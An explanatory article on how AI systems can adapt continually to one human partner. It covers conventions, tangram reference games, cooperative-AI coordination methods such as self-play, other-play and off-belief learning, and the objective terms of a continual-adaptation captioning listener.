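# Continual adaptation of AI systems to a human partner

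## What does it mean for an AI system to adapt to one person?

Continual adaptation is the attempt to let an AI system keep learning from one particular person while it goes on working with that person. Developers train most AI models on data from a very large number of people and then give everyone the same model. The person who works with it every day, its partner, has words, habits and preferences of their own, and has to explain them again and again to a model that never learns them. (A partner can also be another AI agent, as long as the two interact repeatedly.)

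*Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication* (Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a nurse who visits a bedridden patient at home. The first time the patient wants a certain medicine, they have to explain that it is for back pain and that it is in the bathroom, in a small blue bottle labeled Flexeril. After a week of care, the patient asks for the "back meds" and the nurse brings the right bottle. The nurse's English has hardly changed, and the next patient can still talk to the nurse in the ordinary way. An AI system that adapts to one person likewise has to learn what that person means by a phrase without forgetting what it means to everyone else.

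### Conventions between two people

"Back meds" is a small convention. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis based his account of conventions on coordination problems, situations in which people want their actions to fit together and there is more than one way to do that. *Convention for One Thought* (2026), a philosophy paper, still treats Lewis's account as arguably the received view and uses greetings as the standard example. Some groups shake hands and others bow, and either works, but a group has to settle on one.

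Lewis first roughly defined a convention as a regularity in how the members of a population behave in a recurring situation, where everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform if the others do. They have this preference because the situation is a coordination problem and general conformity solves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) also gives his refined version. It adds, among other things, that there must be an alternative regularity that people would have wanted to follow if nearly everyone else had followed it, and that all of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

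The population can be as small as two people, as in Lewis's opening example of a pair who must meet every week. At first they make a new appointment each time, later one of them just says "See you here next week," and eventually both turn up without saying anything. The nurse and the patient are in the same position. Either "the blue bottle" or "the Flexeril" would have worked for them.

Philosophers have since objected to nearly every clause of the definition. Tyler Burge's objection is the most useful when one party is a machine. Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their language is still conventional, because its arbitrariness depends on the situation and not on what the speakers think about it. Experimenters go further and look only at behaviour. Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics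 of learning in repeated reference games*, count a convention as formed when a pair has converged on expressions that are accurate, stable and different from the ones the pair began with. This test can be applied to a language model without deciding whether the model has expectations.

Papers differ somewhat in how they use the word "convention". *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for agreement across a whole community and calls agreement between a single pair a "conceptual pact". Lewis's definition of convention covers both.

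### The repeated reference game

Most of the evidence on how pairs form conventions comes from one laboratory task, the repeated reference game. A speaker and a listener see the same set of pictures, usually in different orders. The pictures are often tangrams, abstract figures that are made of a few geometric pieces and have no ordinary names. On each trial, the speaker privately learns which picture is the target and describes it, and the listener picks one. In the usual modern version, the speaker then sees what the listener picked, and the listener sees the true target. Each picture is the target several times, and the partners stay the same. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) defines a trial as a triple of target, utterance and guess. The pair succeeds when the guess matches the target, and both players can draw on all earlier trials.

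The psychologists Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer reported in 1964 that people's descriptions of a figure get shorter as they refer to it repeatedly. Hawkins, Frank and Goodman give the example of a figure first described as an "upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and eventually as just "martini".

*Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) is the classic measurement of how people's descriptions get shorter as they work together. In each of eight pairs, two Stanford students sat on opposite sides of an opaque screen with identical sets of 12 tangram cards. One student, the director, had to get the other to arrange the cards in a given order, and each pair did this six times, with a new order each time. Directors averaged 41 words and 3.7 speaking turns per figure in the first round, and 8 words and about one turn in the sixth. One director first described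 a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and ended up calling it "the ice skater".

Descriptions can also get shorter within a round because fewer cards remain, so less description is needed to single one out. In the first round, the word count dropped by 4.6 words with each successive position, but in the sixth it dropped by only 0.4, although the cards ran out exactly as before. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs took this as evidence that by then the pairs were relying on descriptions they had already accepted together, which depend little on which other cards remain.

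Practice is another mundane explanation, but larger studies count against it. Hawkins, Frank and Goodman ran an online version with 83 usable pairs, each playing 72 trials. Directors shortened a description more after the listener had picked correctly than after an error. This effect was specific to that figure and did not appear on the next trial, which had a different target. The share of listeners who sent at least one message, often a question, fell from 75% in the first block to 4% in the last. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), a study of 151 pairs, compared figures that kept returning with control figures. People chose faster as the game went on, but they sped up significantly more for the returning figures.

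The labels are also arbitrary in roughly Lewis's sense. In the 83-pair study, a director's successive descriptions of a figure grew more alike as the game went on, while descriptions from different pairs grew less alike. For the same figure, several pairs settled on "ghost", others on "angel" or "flying", and many on a label no other pair used. The final labels were not random, though, since more than half of their words came from the pair's first description, and words that the director had at first used for only one figure were the most likely to remain.

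The shorthand that two partners develop is specific to that pair. *Coordinating beliefs in conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) describes two partners who needed 54 words for a figure at first, 11 by the third round and four by the sixth. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) replots data from that experiment, in which a newcomer replaced the listener after six rounds. Speakers went back to long descriptions, then shortened them again with the new partner. Misunderstandings stayed rare throughout, at about 2.3%, so the speakers judged well how much the newcomer needed to hear.

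Two AI systems can use the same words without having adapted to each other. Wang and colleagues compared 45 pairs of agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025, with 42 human pairs in a tangram game. They then built artificial pairs by splicing together rounds from two different real pairs that were describing the same target at a similar stage. Among humans, wording matched more closely within real pairs than within spliced ones, and the gap grew over time. Among agents, the overlap was close to its maximum in both real and spliced pairs, with no detectable difference between them. The agents succeeded in 95% of rounds, but they used long descriptions that any copy of the same model would have produced.

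*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports seemingly more favourable results. Accuracy and the overlap between successive descriptions rose in human pairs, AI pairs and mixed pairs. But rising overlap alone cannot show that the wording is specific to the pair, and the human pairs' messages were the shortest at the start and shrank the fastest.

### The problem in symbols

Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues treat adaptation as a problem of inference. The system cannot look up what its partner means by a word, so it has to work this out from what the partner has said and done. Write Θ (capital theta) for the shared model, the one from which adaptation to every partner starts. Write θⁱ for the way partner i in particular uses language, and Dⁱ for the record of exchanges with that partner: what the partner said, and what they turned out to mean. Bayes' rule then gives

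P(θⁱ | Dⁱ, Θ) ∝ P(Dⁱ | θⁱ) P(θⁱ | Θ)

The left side is the probability of each candidate θⁱ given the record. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the right side gives each candidate a score, and dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives that candidate's probability.

The prior, P(θⁱ | Θ), represents the system's assumptions about this partner before any interaction, given how people in general talk. A good prior has more certainty about some words than others. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues use the example of a doctor, who can safely assume that a new patient shares the usual meaning of "dog" but should be much less sure about "sclerotic aorta".

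The likelihood, P(Dⁱ | θⁱ), measures how well a candidate θⁱ explains the record Dⁱ. It is the probability that the partner would have said these things in these situations if they used words the way θⁱ describes.

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how the prior and the evidence combine. Suppose "back meds" could mean the medicine for the patient's back or the medicine at the back of the shelf, and the prior favours the back-pain reading by four to one. The patient then asks for the "back meds" and wants the bottle at the back of the shelf, which is eight times as probable under the shelf reading. The odds become two to one for the shelf, and a second such request makes them sixteen to one. Had the prior favoured back pain by a hundred to one, the system would still favour that reading by 12.5 to one after the first request. This would be unhelpful if the patient really does use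 the phrase to mean the shelf, but appropriate if the patient had misspoken.

A large neural network has only one value of θⁱ at a time, so it cannot keep a separate probability for every possible value. Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues therefore approximate the rule. They start with the shared model and train it a little after each exchange to produce a partner-specific model. This training stands in for the likelihood, and a penalty for moving away from the shared model stands in for the prior.

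### What changes inside the system

A neural network uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to turn inputs into outputs. Developers first set these weights by training the network on a broad collection of data, a long stage called pretraining. Training a pretrained model further on narrower data is called fine-tuning. In each step of training, called a gradient step, the training program calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error on some examples, then moves the weight slightly in that direction. Any change to the stored weights is called a weight update, and it lasts after a conversation ends.

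In-context adaptation does not change the model's weights, so the model behaves differently only because its input contains information about the partner. In one condition of *Tailored to you* (2026), the researchers put a summary of past conversations into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with the user's messages. They told the model to tailor its replies to the summary without revealing that it had one. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) lists in-context adaptation alongside fine-tuning and retrieval, in which software fetches relevant items from an external store. It also notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have all adopted some form of memory that persists between sessions.

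An adapter lets developers make a lasting change for each person without creating a whole new model. It is a small set of extra weights that they train while the shared model stays frozen. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two much thinner tables to an existing table of weights. A table of 4,000 by 4,000 has 16 million entries, while two thin tables of width eight have 64,000 in total. *Aplaud* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the personal part further by splitting the adapter into a frozen piece that all users share and a small correction for each user, partly to save storage and partly because each user supplies so little training data.

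Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. It happens because the network uses the same weights for many purposes, so a change that helps with one partner's phrases can make it worse at something unrelated. Adapting to one partner can therefore reduce the model's general competence, meaning how well it handles tasks, topics and people outside that interaction.

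Two common precautions are regularisation and replay. Regularisation adds a penalty for unwanted change to the training objective. The penalty is often a KL divergence, which measures how far the adapted model's output probability distribution is from the shared model's and is zero when the two are the same. Replay mixes stored earlier examples with the new ones.

All of these methods face a trade-off between learning too much from one person's data and learning too little. One person provides little data, and it covers few topics. The patient may mention medicine three times a day and never mention cats, tax or the weather. A system that learns strongly from so little data can get worse at everything the data don't cover, and it can mistake slips of the tongue for habits. Learning weakly avoids these problems, but the system then adapts too little to the person. In-context adaptation avoids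 damaging the weights, but a few past remarks can still have too much or too little influence on the next reply.

### Meanings and likings

The discussion so far has been about learning what a person means, but much of the work on personalising language models is about learning what a person likes. The patient, for example, may want the pills with warm water and no conversation before breakfast. These preferences differ from conventions in ways that affect the evidence.

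A convention exists only if both people know it, so "back meds" isn't one until the nurse learns what the patient means, while the patient likes warm water whether or not the nurse ever finds out. Mistakes about conventions can also be easier to notice. If the nurse misunderstands the phrase and brings the wrong bottle, both of them see the mistake at once, but a nurse who misreads a preference may get only a half-hearted thank-you and learn very little from it. Researchers can score every trial of a reference game because the rules fix the right answer. Preferences have no fixed right answer, so researchers have to ask people what they prefer or infer it from what they do. Li and colleagues, for example, test their system on predicting how each person will answer survey questions.

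The equation can also describe a person's tastes if θⁱ stands for those instead of meanings. Everyday requests often involve both. Someone who asks for "the short version" has a preference about length and a private idea of what counts as short. But success with one is weak evidence of success with the other, since a model could predict most of a patient's survey answers and still misunderstand which bottle the patient wants.

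## Why is adapting to a partner a problem of cooperation?

Two cooks share a kitchen that runs in a ring around a counter. If both walk clockwise, they stay out of each other's way, and the same is true if both walk counterclockwise. If they pick opposite directions, they collide and the soup is late for both of them. With one point for a clear path and none for a collision, the game looks like this:

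| | Partner walks clockwise | Partner walks counterclockwise |
|---|---|---|
| You walk clockwise | 1 | 0 |
| You walk counterclockwise | 0 | 1 |

Both cooks receive the same payoff, so each cell holds a single number and the game is a common-payoff game. The cooks have no reason to compete or mislead each other, but they can still fail. A cook who thinks the partner will walk clockwise with probability p earns p on average by going clockwise and 1 − p by going the other way. The best choice depends entirely on p, which the cook can't work out from the rules of the kitchen, however fast or good at planning the cook is. The cook needs information about this particular partner, just as the nurse needs to know what this patient means by "back meds".

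### Practising with yourself

Developers often train game-playing agents by self-play, in which a program learns by controlling all the players. Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess and Go, which are two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that the solutions of such games are interchangeable. If each side has several optimal strategies, any of them works against any of the other side's, so it doesn't matter which one self-play finds.

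In the ring kitchen, one training run may produce two cooks that move clockwise, while another may produce two that move counterclockwise. Each pair gets a perfect score, but a cook from one run scores zero when paired with a cook from the other.

The other player's mistakes also have different effects in competitive and common-payoff games. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example of each. In the competitive game, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent expects 3 points but gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the common-payoff game, an agent that plans for a perfect partner expects 8 points but gets 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

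The researchers tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, with five kitchen layouts, including a ring. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both of them 20 points. The researchers recorded roughly 16 games between people in each layout, then used half of the recordings to train a model that imitates human play and the other half to train a second imitator. The second imitator stood in for a human partner in tests. Some agents learned by self-play, some by playing within a population of other agents, and some by playing with the first imitator.

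The self-play and population agents did very well when paired with themselves and far worse with the human stand-in. An agent trained directly with the stand-in did much better with it, so clumsy human play can't explain the whole drop. The agents that had practised with the first imitator came closer to that agent's performance than the self-play and population agents did.

Sixty people then each played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agent that had practised with an imitator beat the other two types in three layouts and roughly matched the better of them in the rest. The advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned how to get good results out of the self-play agents, which the stand-in could not do. In the ring kitchen, for example, a self-play agent usually acted as if everyone would walk in one particular direction during a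 given part of the task. It kept colliding with the person until the person gave way, so only the person adapted.

### Recent results with people

Training on human data is harder because people play in different ways. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a study in which 25 people followed a variety of conventions in the ring kitchen. Of the four agents tested, only the one trained with deliberately different partners beat the average score that people got with an expert human partner.

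Carroll and colleagues had also suggested that an agent might learn more general habits if it worked in many different kitchens. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that Jha and colleagues found some support for this in 2025, when self-play across many kitchens produced agents that worked better with people. But training in many kitchens doesn't get rid of conventions. When Zhang and colleagues trained several agents this way and put each one in the same corner of the ring with an onion, some set off clockwise and others counterclockwise.

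They therefore trained a new agent with these agents as its partners, including half-trained versions so that it would also play with weak partners. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which is hard without anticipating the partner. Seventy-three people played with it and with five other agents in two layouts it had not trained on. It outscored all five, although four of them had trained on exactly those layouts, and people rated it the most adaptive. But its adaptation was fairly coarse. Its internal state tracked how skilled its partner was, but Zhang and colleagues found no detailed representation of what a particular partner intended. Each game also lasted only 200 time steps, so the result is little evidence of how well an agent could get to know someone over weeks.

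People are still harder partners for AI agents than other agents are. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played Overcooked with several kinds of agents, and the human-agent pairs generally scored lower than pairs of agents. The paper attributes this to differences in how experienced the people were. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved over repeated episodes as they worked out shared strategies, while the performance of human-AI pairs stayed flat. The agent may still have been a good partner, since it started with a working strategy and the human pairs had to build theirs from scratch. But the result does suggest that playing well in a first game is different from improving with a partner.

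### Avoiding arbitrary conventions

An agent can deal with an unknown partner by avoiding choices that only work if the partner happens to make the same arbitrary choice. Hu, Lerer and colleagues study agents that must cooperate with a partner they have never met, without first learning together (*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2020). The agents' designers may agree beforehand on a general training method, but not on what to do in a particular game.

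In the paper's main example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Nothing in the rules distinguishes the nine, so two players who guess among them match one time in nine and score about 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the only one that both players can single out by reasoning, and if both do so they score 0.9. Self-play doesn't find this solution, because an agent playing with itself can always settle on the same 1-point lever.

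Other-play changes the training so that the agent can't rely on such private agreements. The designer first specifies the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling it that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged, such as swapping two of the nine levers. The agent still trains with a copy of itself, but the training program relabels the copy's game at random. Let J(π¹, π²) be the expected payoff when the two players follow strategies π¹ and π². Self-play maximises J(π¹, π²), while other-play maximises

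E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

where φ is a randomly chosen symmetry and E_φ is the average over all of them. If the agent settles on lever three, its relabelled partner pulls lever three only one time in nine. If it settles on the 0.9 lever, no relabelling makes any difference. Hu and colleagues prove that when both designers use other-play, neither can gain by switching to another training method, and no other stable pair of methods pays more. The proof assumes that the levers carry no meaningful labels. Real people might both choose a lever simply because it is red.

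The researchers also tried other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players score up to 25 points by building stacks of cards in five colours, and can tell each other about their hands only through a limited number of hints about colour or rank. The third wrong play ends the game. Standard self-play agents averaged 23.97 points with themselves but only 2.52 with agents from other training runs. With other-play, the average with agents from other training runs rose to 15.32.

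Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. That self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random seed used in training, so its score with other agents was a poor predictor of its score with people.

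Newer methods have improved on other-play. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with simulated partners, which were trained to imitate human play in more than 100,000 two-player Hanabi games from an online site. Agents trained with off-belief learning averaged 21.04 points, against 13.91 for other-play and 10.16 for self-play. Off-belief learning starts with an agent that takes past moves more or less at face value, then trains further agents in stages, each of which interprets moves as if the agent from the previous stage had made them. It used no human data, yet beat methods that learned from a small sample of human games. No live people took part in these tests.

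Other-play can also fail to single out one solution. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a two-round lever game in which the players see each other's first choice. If they match in the first round, they can both repeat that lever or both switch to the other one. The two policies score equally well under other-play, but a player who repeats won't match a player who switches.

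Another difficulty is that people rely on conventions and expect their partners to do the same. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) calculated how often Hanabi plays would fail if players knew only what the hints literally said and which cards they could see. Pairs of people failed 26.2 percentage points less often than that calculated rate. The difference was 16.4 points for people with AI partners and close to zero for pairs of simple rule-based agents. So people inferred a lot from hints beyond their literal content, but less when the partner was an AI. The difference does not measure convention alone, because a partner who tends to hint at playable cards also produces one. The human-AI games come from a 2017 study, and two people account for more than half of the human plays.

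Language models often make the opposite mistake and assume conventions that nobody has established. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of models on a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can signal without losing points by switching a light on or leaving it off, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall that hides the animal from Bob. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. If Bob is equally likely to read the light either way and always guesses, signalling scores 0 on average, while removing the wall guarantees 5. Yet Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for the cat, and GPT-5.2 reasoned that "on" naturally meant the dog.

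A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led the models to remove the wall. In other games, where the pair had time to form a convention as they played, the same instruction kept them on the safe option and they never formed one. Stronger models don't reliably do better. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

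### Learning the partner's conventions

The alternative is to take the partner's habits as given and learn them. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) calls this problem ad hoc teamwork and compares it to strangers in a park who rush to help an injured cyclist. They all want to help, but they don't know which of them has a phone or first aid training. To compare two agents as teammates, the paper proposes drawing a capable team from a pool, removing a random member and substituting each agent in turn. The agent whose teams have the higher total score over many such trials counts as the better teammate.

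The test reflects the practical constraint that the designer controls only one member of the team. Other-play works best if the partner's designer uses it too, but no one can retrain the patient. Stone and colleagues say that if a teammate's strategy is fixed, the agent should simply learn it and play the best response. The problem becomes much harder when the teammate is also learning.

The lever game shows when learning is worth the trouble. Hu and colleagues' game lasts one round, but suppose the same two players meet for T rounds. If both always reason their way to the 0.9 lever, they earn 0.9T. Now suppose instead that the partner has picked one of the nine better levers and will never change. A player who guesses among the nine in the first round expects 1/9 of a point, then copies the partner and earns 1 in every later round. The expected total is

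1/9 + (T − 1) = T − 8/9

This is more than 0.9T once T is greater than 80/9, or about 8.9. The cautious pair is still ahead after eight rounds, with 7.2 points against 7.11, but is behind after nine, with 8.1 against 8.11. The gap grows with every round after that.

The example makes learning look easy because the player sees exactly which lever the partner pulled, one observation is enough, and the partner never changes. A failed round loses only the missed point. If each mismatch also deducted 10 points, learning would give a higher total score only from the 98th round on. The case for learning conventions rather than avoiding them is therefore strongest when a relationship is long and mistakes do little harm, and weakest when partners meet briefly or early mistakes are dangerous. Home nursing combines a long relationship with dangerous mistakes, such as giving the patient the wrong bottle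 of medicine.

The result also depends on the partner keeping the same lever. If both players copy each other after a mismatch, they swap levers and keep missing. If each instead tosses a coin to decide whether to keep their own lever or copy the other's, they have an even chance of matching in each round. They lose about 16/9 points to misses on average, so their expected total beats that of the 0.9 lever only from the 18th round. This is a simple case of Stone and colleagues' warning about teammates who also learn.

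A player could combine the two approaches by starting with the 0.9 lever and then copying whatever the partner did. With a partner who also reasons to the 0.9 lever, this earns the full 0.9T. With a stubborn partner who always pulls one of the other nine, it earns T − 1, which is on average only a ninth of a point less than guessing first. An AI system could similarly start with behaviour that most people would understand and then move towards the habits of the person it works with. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, the system would choose its first move from the prior and then adapt to the evidence.

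Training an agent to work well with a partner at their first meeting doesn't necessarily teach it to learn from later ones, so combining the two skills is harder in practice. Dizdarević and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Nekoei and colleagues in which zero-shot methods struggled to adapt to new partners. Hayler and colleagues note that an agent using off-belief learning would discard a convention formed during play, because it interprets the history as if its partner had been acting at random. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues suggested that an agent could carry several models of how people play and pick the one that best fits its current partner, or it could train specifically to adapt quickly. With either approach, the agent has to distinguish the rules of the task, which apply to everyone, from the habits of one partner.

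### When the payoffs are not the same

Dafoe and colleagues proposed making cooperation a research field of its own within AI. They organise it around understanding, communication, commitment, and institutions such as laws and social norms.

Understanding means taking into account what others will do and the beliefs and preferences behind their actions. Adapting in the lever game depends almost entirely on understanding, because the player only has to predict the partner's next choice.

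The players in the lever game could solve it at once if they could talk, and an assistant that is unsure what a phrase means can often ask. But asking takes effort, and the answer helps only if both sides already share enough background to interpret it. Dafoe and colleagues describe this common ground as an investment that takes effort at first and makes later messages easier. In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's tangram game, players put that effort into long first descriptions, which allowed them to use shorter ones later.

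Commitment means making promises or threats that others can believe. It matters most when someone could gain by breaking an agreement, which can't happen if both parties always receive the same payoff. Predictability still helps when payoffs are the same. The stubborn partner in the lever game is easy to work with because the player only has to see their choice once to know what they will do from then on.

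An assistant that works for one person is mostly outside the centre of this field. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "horizontal" coordination, between parties whose interests all count, from "vertical" coordination, between a person and a machine meant to serve that person. If the machine's aims match what the person intends, the two have a pure common interest. Common-payoff experiments start with that common interest, but the developer of a real assistant has to create it.

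*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example of how cooperation can fail. In a version of Overcooked with both onions and tomatoes, a person dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. An agent trained to maximise the official score ignores this preference and adds onions to the person's tomato soup, which makes the soup worthless. Both players receive the same points, but the person also wants something the points don't measure.

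A deployed assistant has no official score. People can't fully state their preferences, as Dafoe and colleagues note, and may not be aware of all of them. The developer may also want things the user does not, such as longer sessions, and people outside the conversation may be harmed in ways that neither party considers. When interests diverge, honest communication and credible commitment matter much more, because one side can gain by misleading the other.

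Diverging interests also make the partner's behaviour harder to interpret. A cook who picks up only tomatoes may be leaving the onions for the agent to fetch, or may want tomato soup, in which case the agent should not fetch onions. The agent cannot tell which from the cook's first few trips to the tomato crate.

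## How can a pretrained model be updated after each exchange with a person?

In a reference game, the listener learns at the end of each trial which picture the speaker meant, which avoids the ambiguity of the tomato crate. Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues used this feedback to build an AI listener that changes its weights after every message from its partner. They presented an early version at a 2019 workshop and the full method at a 2020 conference. The model is very small by today's standards, but the method is simple enough to follow part by part, and the researchers removed parts in turn to see what each contributed.

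### A captioning model as a listener

The shared model is an image-captioning network. One part turns a photograph into a list of numbers, and another, an older kind of language model called an LSTM, turns those numbers into a caption one word at a time. The network learned from COCO, a public collection of photographs of everyday things with several human captions for each. During a game only the language part is updated, so a partner can change the model's caption but not the numbers that represent the photograph.

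The same network can produce and interpret messages. To produce a message, it searches for a probable caption for the target picture. To interpret one, it calculates how probable the partner's message would be as a caption for each picture on the screen, then picks the picture that gives the highest probability. The method uses the model's own captions to estimate how the partner talks, so training the model to write captions like the partner's also makes it better at interpreting the partner's messages.

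Each game has 24 trials, with each of four photographs as the target six times. To make sets that were hard for the shared model, Hawkins and colleagues used the model's visual features to sort photographs into 100 groups. Each set combined one photograph from a group with its three nearest neighbours, so a set might contain four similar cats. People could easily tell the pictures apart, but the shared model mostly could not.

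After each trial, the training program takes one new example, the message u and the target o, and runs six gradient steps to increase an objective with four terms. The model starts the next trial with the new weights.

### What a message means and what it rules out

The simplest thing to learn from a trial is that the message describes the target. The network chooses one word at a time, so the likelihood of a whole message is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the picture and the words before it:

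P(u | o) = P(w₁ | o) × P(w₂ | o, w₁) × …

Suppose the partner calls the target "fluffy cat", and the model gives "fluffy" a probability of 0.1 as the first word and "cat" a probability of 0.2 as the next. The likelihood of the message is the product of the two, 0.02. If an update raises the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.3, the likelihood rises to 0.06.

In a set of four cats, the same update might make "fluffy cat" more likely for all of them, which would not help the listener choose. The objective therefore also includes the contrastive likelihood, which measures how well the message singles out the target from the set of pictures C. If every picture is equally likely to be the target beforehand, it is simply the target's share of the total:

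P(o | u, C) = P(u | o) / [sum of P(u | o′) over every picture o′ in C]

The table continues the invented example.

| | Target | Cat 2 | Cat 3 | Cat 4 | Probability of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.40 |
| After a useful update | 0.060 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.71 |
| After an update that triples everything | 0.060 | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.40 |

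The listener would have picked the right cat before the update, but only by a small margin. Both updates raise the target's utterance likelihood by the same amount, and only the contrastive likelihood distinguishes them. The contrastive likelihood is based on the assumption that a partner who wanted one of the other cats would probably have said something else. The objective gives the log utterance likelihood a weight of 1.0 and the log contrastive likelihood a weight of 0.1.

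Hawkins and colleagues tested the contrastive term by taking the messages that 57 people had sent to the listener and simulating the same games without that term. The simulated listener still improved, but it gave the target a significantly lower probability than the full version did.

The contrastive term makes a more visible difference when the model speaks. When the four pictures looked alike, the shared model started by giving them all the same caption. In simulated games where the listener always chose correctly, the full version soon used a different label for each picture. Without the term, the captions kept sharing most of their words, and the model often ended up using the same one-word label for several pictures.

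### Getting a short name from a long description

A listener model that has learned "two men are sitting on a bench" also has to understand shorter phrases such as "two men" or "the bench" a few trials later. Ordinary training on the full sentence does little to prepare it for them. This training raises the probability of the sentence's opening words, but it favours "two men are" as much as "two men", and it always favours the full sentence more than any part of it.

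Hawkins and colleagues therefore use a grammatical parser to find every noun phrase in the message and treat each one as another description of the same target. In the example sentence, the parser finds "two men" and "a bench". At each gradient step, the program draws a batch of eight from the sentence and its phrases. The 2019 version instead used every subset of the sentence's words, kept in their original order. A seven-word sentence has 127 of these, and most are useless fragments such as "two are on".

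The added phrases are guesses about what the partner would say. If two of the four pictures show a bench, the speaker may have needed the whole sentence to tell them apart, but the program will still train on "a bench" as a name for the target. The next trials can correct this, because the listener receives feedback when it chooses the wrong picture.

Without the noun phrases, the speaking version of the model didn't shorten its messages, because each success reinforced only the whole caption. Hawkins and colleagues also tried replacing the phrases with a penalty on length, applied when the model chose among its 25 best captions. This shortened the messages, but mainly by cutting off their ends. "A living room filled with lots of furniture" became "a living room" and then "a living", while the full method reached "living room" and kept it.

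A preference for short messages can work better if it is part of the earlier training. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* describes a speaker that was trained in simulated games to balance success against message cost and then formed conventions with human listeners. Hawkins and colleagues expected that a network that models sentence structure better would not need the added phrases. The phrases are therefore best understood as a fix for a weakness of the LSTM, whereas the contrastive term addresses something that any listener has to learn.

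### Staying close to the shared model

The first two terms adapt the model to one person and four pictures. Taking only six small steps per trial limits how far the weights move, but a small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour, so the third term penalises changes in behaviour directly. At each gradient step, the program draws 50 random photographs from the whole collection and compares the captions that the shared model and the adapted model would give them, which requires keeping a copy of the shared model.

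The comparison uses the KL divergence. Suppose that at some point in a caption for an unseen picture, the shared model gives three possible next words the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and that adaptation has changed these to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. These numbers are again invented. The divergence is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085

The penalty is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. The weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 are the shared model's probabilities, so the penalty is greatest when the adapted model stops using words to which the shared model gives high probability. Raising the probability of a word that the shared model almost never uses adds fairly little to the penalty, so the adapted model can still learn a partner's unusual vocabulary.

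Comparing whole captions is much harder than comparing single words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁴⁰ possible sequences of ten words, far too many to add up. Fortunately, the divergence between two sentences splits into a sum over positions. For two words, it is

KL(w₁, w₂) = KL(w₁) + [average of KL(w₂ | w₁) over the first words w₁]

where the average weights each first word by its probability under the shared model. The same step works for longer sentences, but each average still runs over every possible beginning. Hawkins and colleagues replace the average with a single case. They take the shared model's most probable first word, compare the two models' predictions for the second word given that beginning, then add the most probable second word and continue to the end of the caption.

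This makes the calculation cheap, but it can understate the change. Continue the three-word example and suppose that the divergence at the second word is 0.02 after the most probable first word, 0.30 after the next and 0.50 after the last. The exact average is

0.7 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.124

The true total is then 0.085 + 0.124 = 0.209, while the approximation gives 0.085 + 0.02 = 0.105, about half as much. An adapted model could leave its most likely captions intact but change considerably on less likely ones, and the penalty would not count most of that change.

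The last term is replay, which Hawkins and colleagues call local rehearsal. The program stores all earlier messages from the partner with their targets and includes a sample of them in every gradient step. The store initially holds the captions the shared model would give the four pictures. Replay stops the latest message from overwriting earlier ones in the same game, while the KL penalty protects captions for pictures outside the game.

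The full objective is

1.0 · log P(u | o) + 0.1 · log P(o | u, C) − 0.5 · KL + 0.3 · R

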